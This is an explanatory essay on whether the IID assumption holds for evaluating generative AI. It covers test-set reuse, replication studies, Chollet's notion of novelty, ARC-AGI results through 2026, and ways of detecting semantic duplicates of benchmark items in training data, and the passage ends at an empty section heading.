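# The IID assumption in generative AI evaluation: where it breaks down and what could replace it

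## What a held-out test measures and what "IID" assumes

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from a large collection of examples, called the training data, instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A generative model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, produces text, images or computer code. A classifier, an older kind of model, only picks a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam".

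Developers usually evaluate a model on a held-out test, a set of examples kept out of training. Using the score to predict how the model will do on future examples relies on the IID assumption. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that each example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of a single die.

In the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that the IID assumption is "broken beyond repair" for generative AI. Whether they are right depends on what "IID" means, and researchers use the term for at least four different assumptions.

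### The train-test split

Held-out testing is older than the theory most people now cite for it. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an early case. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten capitals and digits from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, whose character-recognition method had done badly on these data, asked for a copy. He trained on 40 of the writers and kept the other 10 for testing, which may have been the first time anyone split data this way. His method got about 60% of the test characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got 41.7% wrong.

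Because Bledsoe and Chow had used the same split, anyone could compare their scores, and this comparability is most of what makes a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and test sets, a scoring method, and a public leaderboard. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) gives two rules. Researchers may do anything they like with the training set, and models are ranked by their performance on the test set.

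Benchmarks for generative models often contain only test items, such as maths problems with known answers or reported bugs from real software projects for the model to fix. The developers have already trained the model, typically on an enormous amount of web text, and it can be very hard to tell what that text included.

### From a score to an error rate

Suppose a test has $n$ items, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$. Write $f$ for the model, and let the loss $\ell$ be 0 when the model gets an item right and 1 when it gets it wrong. (Where an answer can be partly right, $\ell$ can take values in between.) The *empirical error* is the share of the test that the model got wrong:

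$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Hardly anyone cares about those particular $n$ items for their own sake. The quantity of interest is the *expected error*, the share the model would get wrong if the testing went on for ever with new draws from a population $P$:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\big]$$

Nobody can observe $R(f)$ directly. A 1963 result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how far the observed figure is likely to stray from it:

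$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The inequality relates three quantities: the margin $\varepsilon$, the number of items $n$, and the probability of being wrong by more than the margin. Given any two, one can solve for the third, as *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) does. With 1,000 items and a 5% chance of exceeding the margin, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/2000}\approx 0.043$, or 4.3 percentage points either way. A model that scores 82% on such a test then has a true accuracy between about 78% and 86%, and on this bound alone, a rival that scores 85% might actually be less accurate. The margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so 100 items give ±13.6 points and 10,000 give ±1.4.

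These margins are somewhat conservative because Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the losses except that they lie between 0 and 1. For items scored right or wrong, exact methods give somewhat narrower margins.

The bound is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's size or training algorithm. A rival body of theory tries to predict performance on new data from the training error and the complexity of the model, without a held-out test, but Sculley and colleagues call its bounds "much too loose to be of practical value", and few practitioners would disagree. Testing several models at once widens the margin only modestly. For 100 models fixed beforehand, the margin on 1,000 items rises from 4.3 points to 6.4 if all 100 margins must hold simultaneously.

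### Four assumptions under one name

In the textbook setup, which Sculley and colleagues restate, the training set and the test set are both independent draws from one distribution $D$. That statement contains four separate claims.

1. *Item independence.* The test items are independent of one another. Bledsoe's test fell short here: his 360 test characters came from only ten hands, and a method that stumbles on one person's G will probably stumble on the same person's C, so the honest margin is wider than the formula's.
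2. *Target match.* The test items are a random sample from the target population, meaning the set of tasks or uses, with their frequencies, that the score is supposed to describe. For a chatbot in a transit agency's app, that population is the questions riders actually type.
3. *Model independence.* Nobody trained the model on the test items or tuned it to them.
4. *Training match.* The training data came from that same target population.

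To see which of these a test score needs, take the average of the empirical error over all the test sets one might have drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(f)\big]=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X_i),Y_i\big)\big]=R(f)$$

The first step is arithmetic. The second requires target match (every $(X_i,Y_i)$ comes from $P$) and model independence ($f$ is fixed independently of these items). The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Hoeffding's margin also requires item independence, so an unbiased estimate with a valid margin needs the first three assumptions. The calculation does not use the distribution of the training data.

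This agrees with the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for interpreting empirical error as expected error. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent samples from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They add in a footnote that the model need not have been trained for the problem it is tested on. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, describes the classical requirement similarly, as independent samples from the distribution "of interest" that the training process could not access.

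Model independence is the hardest assumption to do without. Talwar showed that when the model may have seen the test items and the evaluator sees only its answers to them, accurate evaluation is feasible if and only if the population is concentrated on a fairly small number of distinct items. A model that has memorised the test and guesses at everything else gives the same test answers as a model that has learned the task. The two differ only on items outside the test, which matters unless the test covers nearly everything people will ask. A test might come close to covering riders' questions about fares, but it could not do so for mathematics as a whole.

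A match between training and test data gives a reason to expect a good score. A model learns whatever regularities help on its training data, including some that have nothing to do with the task. A medical classifier, for example, may learn to recognise which make of scanner produced an image if the hospital sends its sicker patients to one machine. Sculley and colleagues point out that when training and test data come from the same source, the correlations in the training data, including accidental ones, will recur in the test data. They may not recur in data from another source. Hardt and Recht state that generalization in the classical sense means doing well on more data from the same source, and that it does not guarantee good performance on data from any other.

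The US National Institute of Standards and Technology once assembled a collection of handwritten digits in which the training part came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test part from five hundred high school students, so the training data did not match the test data. A score on the students' digits could still be a sound estimate of how a model does on digits by similar students, but there was less reason to expect the score to be high. The MNIST benchmark, which was built from this collection, restored the match by shuffling the two sources together before splitting them again.

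Sculley and colleagues present a held-out score as a reasonable estimate of generalization ability because the training and test data come from a common source. That is true if "generalization" means performance on the distribution the training data came from, which is how they define the classical notion. But it makes the match between training and test data seem more necessary than it is. Without that match, the score still estimates error on whatever population the test items represent.

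### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

For most of the field's history, model independence was the assumption that researchers visibly violated. Statisticians advised locking the test set away and using it only once, at the end. Researchers have instead evaluated models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, keeping the changes that raised the score and dropping the ones that didn't.

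In theory, reusing a test set is quite dangerous. Hardt and Recht describe a way to cheat without learning anything, which is to generate $k$ classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions at random, keep those that score above 50% on the test set, and take their majority vote. The vote is still a coin flip on new data, but on the test set it beats a coin flip by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items. For $k$ models fixed in advance, the largest gap between test accuracy and true accuracy grows only like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. Once $k$ approaches $n$, a test score obtained by this kind of reuse no longer guarantees anything about accuracy on new data.

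Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether anything like this had happened to two of the most heavily used benchmarks in computer vision. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in a thousand. They repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could, down to the instructions for the people labelling the images, and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Then they ran existing models on them. A few of the results:

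| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
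| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed on either dataset.

Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop, which correspond closely to the assumptions above. The first is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images and so can't explain much. The second is adaptivity, which would be a failure of model independence. The third is a difference between the old and new distributions, which would be a failure of target match.

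To separate the last two, Recht and colleagues compared the drop in older and newer models. Newer models come after more years of tuning on the old test set, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose the most accuracy when the test changes. Instead they lost less, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test going with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might still have inflated all the scores by a roughly constant amount, a form of overfitting their method would miss.

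Recht and colleagues suspected that their new images were slightly harder than the originals. ImageNet's makers had asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and had kept those that most workers picked. When Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test that differed only in how often workers had picked the images, average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original test to 2.1 points above it.

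Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the gap to noise in how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images on the share of workers who picked them, but with only ten or so workers per image, some new images got through because their measured share was higher than their true share. With 40 workers per image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 unexplained. The episode is mostly about target match, because a careful team tried to sample the same population twice and didn't quite succeed.

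A cleaner test of model independence came from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores stay secret until the end. Because the division is random, a gap between the two scores points to tuning rather than a change of population. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 of these competitions, also in 2019. In the 34 scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two points in either direction, and public scores were not systematically higher. Five competitions stood out. One had not really been divided at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 test items from just seven people. The competition with the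 most submissions, more than 35,000, showed no large effect.

Roelofs and colleagues did find some overfitting. Among the top tenth of submissions, they saw small gaps, typically under one point, and in several competitions the gaps were more frequent than chance would produce. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test that must remain reliable under this kind of use.

Sculley and colleagues write that they were "deeply surprised" by this line of work. They describe the Kaggle result as a finding about rank order, which is slightly inaccurate. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and deliberately did not analyze rank changes, because chance alone will reorder entries when many are nearly tied. The evidence about ranks comes from the rebuilt image tests.

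Talwar separates benchmarking, which ranks models, from evaluation, which measures how well a single model performs on the population of interest. A test can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. ImageNet's rankings held up, but its accuracy estimates were off by several points when the images became a little harder. Conditions were favourable even then, because the models had mostly learned from a known training set. A model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the test items themselves, so the reassuring results of 2019 can't be assumed to hold for it.

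### The three arguments against IID

Sculley and colleagues wrote their paper at Kaggle, which Google owns, and they recommend competitions like Kaggle's as the remedy. They have a stake in that recommendation, but their three arguments against IID don't depend on it.

The argument from novelty is that testers should choose items unlike anything the model has encountered before, because the generalization that matters for generative AI is success on truly new problems. Its proponents deliberately reject training match, since they consider a common source for training and test data a defect. They are partly concerned about model independence, since a close variant of a test item in the training data can reveal the answer nearly as well as the item itself.

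The argument from conversation is that a chatbot's earlier replies become part of its later inputs, creating feedback loops that "fully break ideas of stationarity". Stationarity means that the distribution producing the inputs stays the same over time or from turn to turn. The argument is an objection to item independence if the items are the turns of a conversation, because each turn depends on the ones before. It is also an objection to target match, because two models that answer differently will then face different inputs, so no single population of inputs exists apart from the model under test.

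The argument from size is that the space of possible texts is so vast that the notion of testing whether two distributions over it are equal is "arguably vacuous". The argument is about whether anyone can check training match, and the same difficulty would apply to checking target match. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede something close to this even for ImageNet, where they describe the IID assumption as "not directly testable" and treat it as a guideline for collecting data.

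## The argument that test items should be new to the model

The argument for novelty has three premises:

1. The purpose of testing a generative model is to find out how it handles problems it has never met.
2. Items drawn from the training distribution are often ones the model has met, or nearly.
3. Success on problems a model has met does not show that it would succeed on problems it hasn't.

Testers should therefore choose items away from the training data.

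Sculley and colleagues illustrate the conclusion with a picture. In a conventional split, training and test points come from the same cloud, and some test points land almost on top of training points. To prevent this, one could draw a small ring around each training example and discard every test item that falls inside one. They leave open how to measure similarity and how wide to make the rings.

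They also give a practical reason. The reasoning problems that are easiest to turn into tests tend to be hard to solve and easy to check, as in mathematics, coding or riddles. A solver that has seen the answer can skip the hard part, so a single exposure spoils that problem and very similar ones. Image classifiers are less vulnerable because one labelled photograph of a cat helps only a little with classifying the next.

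### Chollet's account of generalization

Much of this argument goes back to François Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet objected to measuring AI progress by skill at particular tasks, such as board games. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's benchmark, still uses his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged relative to the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. Under this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a game equally well, the one that needed fewer practice games is more intelligent.

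Chollet sorted systems by how much novelty they can handle:

- *No generalization.* A program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions never faces any uncertainty.
- *Local generalization.* A classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs labels new photographs of cats and dogs. The inputs are new, but they come from a known range that the training data cover densely.
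- *Broad generalization.* A household robot walks into an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee, coping with situations its makers did not foresee.
- *Extreme generalization.* A system takes on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. Chollet's example was human beings.

A classical held-out test measures local generalization. Sculley and colleagues want tests of something further down this list.

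Chollet also distinguished what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. Nearly every middle-game position a chess program faces is new to the program, but its programmers expected such positions and wrote a search procedure to handle them. The usual statistical notion of generalization doesn't account for this help. Chollet wanted problems that neither the system nor its developer had met, because otherwise a tester may credit the system with the developer's intelligence. A ring around each training example can't rule that out, since the developer's knowledge can enter through the program's design. Sculley and colleagues ask for problems the system has not seen "in training or development", but their picture covers only training.

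### What counts as new

An item's novelty has little to do with its difficulty. The sum of two just-picked five-digit numbers may be new to a model but is still easy, while a famous 100-page proof is hard even for a model that has read it many times.

Distribution shift, a change in how often different inputs occur, is also distinct from novelty. When a strike begins, a transit agency's chatbot may get mostly questions about refunds, and every one of those questions might have been in its training data. The absence of contamination is a weaker condition than novelty, because a model may never have seen a test question, or any equivalent of it, and still have been trained on thousands of exercises made from the same template.

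The notion of a new item is harder to apply in particular cases. Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply two random 20-digit numbers. There are about $8\times10^{39}$ ordered pairs of such numbers, so even if the training data contained a trillion worked examples, the chance that a random pair is among them would be less than one in $10^{27}$. The item is almost surely new, but the task is familiar, and the tester may have drawn the item from the same distribution that produced the training examples. A correct answer is good evidence that the model can carry out a multiplication procedure, or call a program that does, but it is no evidence that the model could work out an unfamiliar procedure for itself.

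Recall of an obscure fact is the opposite case. If nothing in the training data bears on the year in which a certain village school opened, even a very intelligent model can only guess. A fair test of knowledge therefore has to ask about things the model encountered in training, though the tester can word the questions in new ways. As a result, strict novelty testing can't cover a large part of what people want from chatbots.

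Then there is a well-known English exam question translated into Finnish. The Finnish text may be entirely new, but a model that knows the English solution only has to recognise the problem. A correct answer shows that the model can carry a solution across languages, which is useful, but the tester wanted to know about physics. (Semantic duplicates of this kind, and ways of measuring similarity, are the subject of the next section.)

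"New" can therefore apply to the text, to the particular problem, or to the kind of task. The Finnish question is new only as text, while the multiplication is a new problem of a familiar kind. Testing for Chollet's broad and extreme generalization requires new kinds of task, which a tester can't get merely by drawing more instances.

### Objections to the premises

One objection to testing models on problems they haven't seen is that much real use is routine. People ask chatbots to reword emails, convert units and explain error messages that thousands of others have already pasted in. Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, consider the view that memorization is enough as long as a model does well on tasks of practical importance. They reply that nobody knows the space of all problems in advance, so nobody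 knows where a memorizing model will fail, and that the world changes too fast for continual memorization to keep up.

The reply is a good reason to run novelty tests alongside tests of routine work, but not to replace them. A transit agency that wants to know how often its chatbot misstates a fare learns very little from the chatbot's score on unfamiliar puzzles. A test of usefulness for some purpose should contain familiar items as often as users bring them. Familiar items only interfere with a test of intelligence in Chollet's sense, though that definition is open to dispute. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's similarly titled paper, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

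Items from the training distribution are often familiar to the model in some tasks but not in others. Questions to a chatbot about the capital of France repeat all the time, while random multiplications, which are independent draws from a fixed distribution, practically never do. Saha and Choudhury point to projections that language models will have used all available public human text between 2026 and 2032, or even earlier, which makes it hard to guarantee that a test item is unseen. They are right about items copied or adapted from existing text, but they go too far in saying that synthetic items won't help, because a random number generator can make an arithmetic problem that no one has seen before.

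A little arithmetic shows how much repetition matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the population is something the model has already met. The expected error from the previous section then splits into two parts:

$$R(f)=p\,R_{\text{met}}(f)+(1-p)\,R_{\text{new}}(f)$$

Suppose $p$, the share of test items a model has already seen, is 0.9 on a test of yes-or-no questions. A model that has memorised the answers to those items and guesses at random on the rest has an expected error of $0.9\times0+0.1\times0.5=0.05$. It scores 95% but has learned nothing it can apply to a new question. If $p$ is only 0.1, the same score is much more informative, because the error on new items can be at most $0.05/0.9$, or about 5.6%. The premise that success on seen items doesn't show success on new ones is therefore correct, but how much it weakens an ordinary test score as evidence depends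 on $p$, which is usually unknown for models trained on much of the web.

The equation also shows that the argument's conclusion is stronger than its premises support. To estimate $R_{\text{new}}$, a tester can draw items from the same distribution as before and discard the ones the model has seen, so there is no need for another distribution. The mathematician David Wolpert proposed a similar measure in the 1990s, called "off-training-set" error, which corresponds to rings of zero width in Sculley and colleagues' picture. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, compare it with the usual IID measure, which counts repeats. They don't think Wolpert's version is clearly better. When the same input can have different correct outputs on different occasions, there is still something to estimate even for a familiar input.

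Success on familiar problems can still be evidence, though not proof, of how a model will do on new ones. The stable ImageNet rankings support this for new instances of the same task. But the rebuilt test showed the same kinds of object as the original, so good results on it are much weaker evidence of how a model will do on a new kind of task.

### Why new items must share something with old ones

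The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show why more distance from the training data isn't always better, even if some distance is good.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six of them and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four ways the two remaining bowls could turn out. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If all four are equally likely, its expected error is

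$$\tfrac14\left(0+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1\right)=\tfrac12$$

The calculation does not depend on how the learner learns. A careful statistician does as well as someone who always predicts "tasty", or who predicts the opposite of what the past suggests. The same holds for any number of inputs, as long as we average equally over every possible labelling and count errors only on inputs outside the training set.

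Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that treating every labelling as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since each unseen bowl is then an independent coin flip and the bowls already tasted carry no information about it. A result that rests on this assumption therefore doesn't show that learning is hopeless. Wolpert doesn't recommend the assumption either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he uses it to prove the more general point that a learner's performance on unseen items depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the problems that actually occur, meaning how well its assumptions mathematically match the distribution of those problems. A learner that beats guessing on one set of problems must do worse than guessing on others.

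*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) avoids the no-free-lunch result with a weaker assumption than one might expect, which is that simpler, more structured problems are more probable. A problem's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Under this assumption, some learners do beat others on average. Some algorithms even do very well on all structured classification problems, although a real computer could only approximate them.

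A test whose items had nothing in common with the training data would measure luck, so the requirement that items be "unlike anything the model has met" can't be taken literally. Evaluators can reasonably ask for new combinations of familiar elements, or for new tasks whose rules a solver can work out from what it already knows.

The same reasoning applies among the test items. Wolpert imagines a scientist who compares several learning methods on held-out data and picks the worst. Averaged over every possible problem, this scientist does as well on the remaining data as one who picks the best. Anyone who trusts a hidden test set or a novelty test assumes that unseen items resemble one another in some useful way, because success on one batch of new problems predicts success on another only if the two have something in common. The rings exclude items but don't define the population that the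 remaining ones represent.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet tried to build such a test with ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles are meant to need only basic knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as what an object is and how to count.

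This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. According to Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule, but the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. Vakde trained a small model from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the visible parts of the evaluation puzzles, and it solved 44% of the first version's public evaluation set. The advantage of such results over commercial models' scores is that anyone can list exactly what the model was trained on.

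Models now score close to the maximum on both grid versions. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%. Scores rose even more abruptly in the foundation's yearly Kaggle competition, where entries must run offline. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on December 4, 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

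It is less clear how new the puzzles still are in Chollet's stricter sense. Their rules are hidden, but their format has been public since 2019, so developers can prepare for it. The 2025 winners relied heavily on synthetic data (artificial examples made for training), according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report. This is permitted and takes skill, but it also lets developers raise their scores by training for a kind of task they know is coming.

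ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what their moves do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch, although the models of the time had nearly saturated the two earlier versions. This supported the premise that success on one sort of problem need not carry over to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released a little later, also scored below 1%.

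The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's results show GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on July 9, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on July 24, and GPT-6 at 99.95% on September 2. The best scores depend on the software around the model, though, as the following results make plain:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
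| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had been puzzled that the model did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games when it could settle the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system around Claude Opus 5 that raised the model's score from 30% to 100%.

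The games are just as new to a model with the adapter as without it, so a gap of 30 or 40 points between the two setups must come from something other than novelty, probably mostly memory of the current game. The low scores of spring and early summer were therefore not a pure measure of how models handle the unfamiliar. But memory doesn't explain the whole rise, since the best score on the standard setup is now 81.2%.

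The results on the conjecture and the games also fit poorly with the idea that there is a single ability to handle novelty. An open mathematical problem has no answer in the training data, so GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded at one kind of new problem while failing at another that most people find easier. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that one should expect this. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that this ability can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices. On this view, surprising failures alone don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. By the same reasoning, neither 1% nor 100% on ARC-AGI-3 should carry too much weight alone.

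The high scores seem to involve more than recall. Greg Kamradt reports in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Its efficiency is close to what Chollet asked for, if one counts only experience within the game and not the enormous amount of training beforehand.

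It is harder to establish whether the games were new to the developers. ARC Prize published 25 of them in March, and any company could then build practice games in the same style. A hidden game can still be a new instance for the model, but this kind of game has been public for most of the year. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

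## How close to the training data is too close

Before anyone can draw the rings that Sculley and colleagues have in mind, they need a measure of similarity and a width. Write $s(t,x)$ for the similarity between a test item $t$ and a training item $x$, and $D$ for the training data. A novelty rule then discards $t$ whenever

$$\max_{x\in D}s(t,x)>\tau$$

that is, whenever the most similar training item exceeds some threshold $\tau$. A bad choice of $s$ or $\tau$ can fail in either direction. It can let in a test item whose solution appears in the training data in different words, or throw out an item that merely concerns the same subject as something in there.

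### Training items that give away the solution

Any rule should at least flag training items that teach the solution to a test item. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, regardless of wording.

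In one example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, the test problem is to find the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training data contain the problem of finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. For example, the string 10010 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, and the largest sum, 2, is the answer.

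This relation runs in only one direction, so it is not really a distance. A training item counts as a duplicate if it requires more than the test item, but not if it requires less. For example, a model that can sort a list of any length can sort a list of five.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data (the examples that turn a text predictor into an assistant), about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, a program retrieved the closest-looking training texts from each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 candidates per dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones it had flagged.

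At least one semantic duplicate was found for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and for 100% of the MBPP items. Plain rewordings in the same language made up only 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different but the same algorithm solved both.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, since they searched only a small part of the pretraining text and the judge missed some real duplicates. But false positives inflate the figures. In a check against human labels, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. At that rate, a search through 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false duplicate for about 99% of items, because $1-0.955^{100}\approx0.99$. The second judge presumably removed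 many of these errors. For 90% of MBPP items, a duplicate also appeared among the very closest matches, which false positives can't explain. Duplicates of MBPP items are therefore clearly common, but the exact figure of 100% should be treated with caution.

The CodeForces figure depends on a fairly generous definition. The second judge could accept a training problem that didn't fully solve the test problem but supplied "significant algorithmic insight" for a major part of it.

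### Shared word sequences

Developers usually filter their data by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or word fragments. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and several later developers adopted the same number. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters instead. These filters need little compute, which matters when the training data contain trillions of words.

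Checks for shared n-grams raise false alarms when a phrase is common. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stock question on the US law school admission test that begins "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". The full phrase has fourteen words, so two questions can share a 13-gram without having anything else in common. The alphabet written out as a Python list causes the same problem.

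The misses are more serious. An MBPP item asks for a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and Olmo 3's training data contain a code snippet that does this under an instruction in Chinese. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters, along with some standard alternatives, on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
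|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-gram) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. That figure may be low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered its data for overlapping text, which could have removed the easiest duplicates before the search began. The table is good evidence that many duplicates get through ordinary filtering, but it doesn't show what share of all duplicates a filter would catch in raw web text.

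### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two-dimensional vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, it is $24/25=0.96$. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Because the measure doesn't depend on exact wording, it can match a paraphrase or translation that an n-gram filter would miss.

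Spiesberger and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the judges' verdicts on 128,408 pairs. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of pairs were duplicates. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and was 60% to 85% above 0.8. No threshold cleanly separates duplicates from non-duplicates. A cutoff of 0.8 would still discard some items that aren't duplicates and would miss duplicates with lower similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical compromise, but a different embedding model could give the same pairs quite different scores.

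The measure also picks up the subject and format of a text, which may have little to do with its solution. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. Apart from some real duplicates, the training texts closest to its items were mostly much easier puzzles of the same type, so a model could solve all the easier puzzles and still fail the test.

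### New combinations of familiar parts

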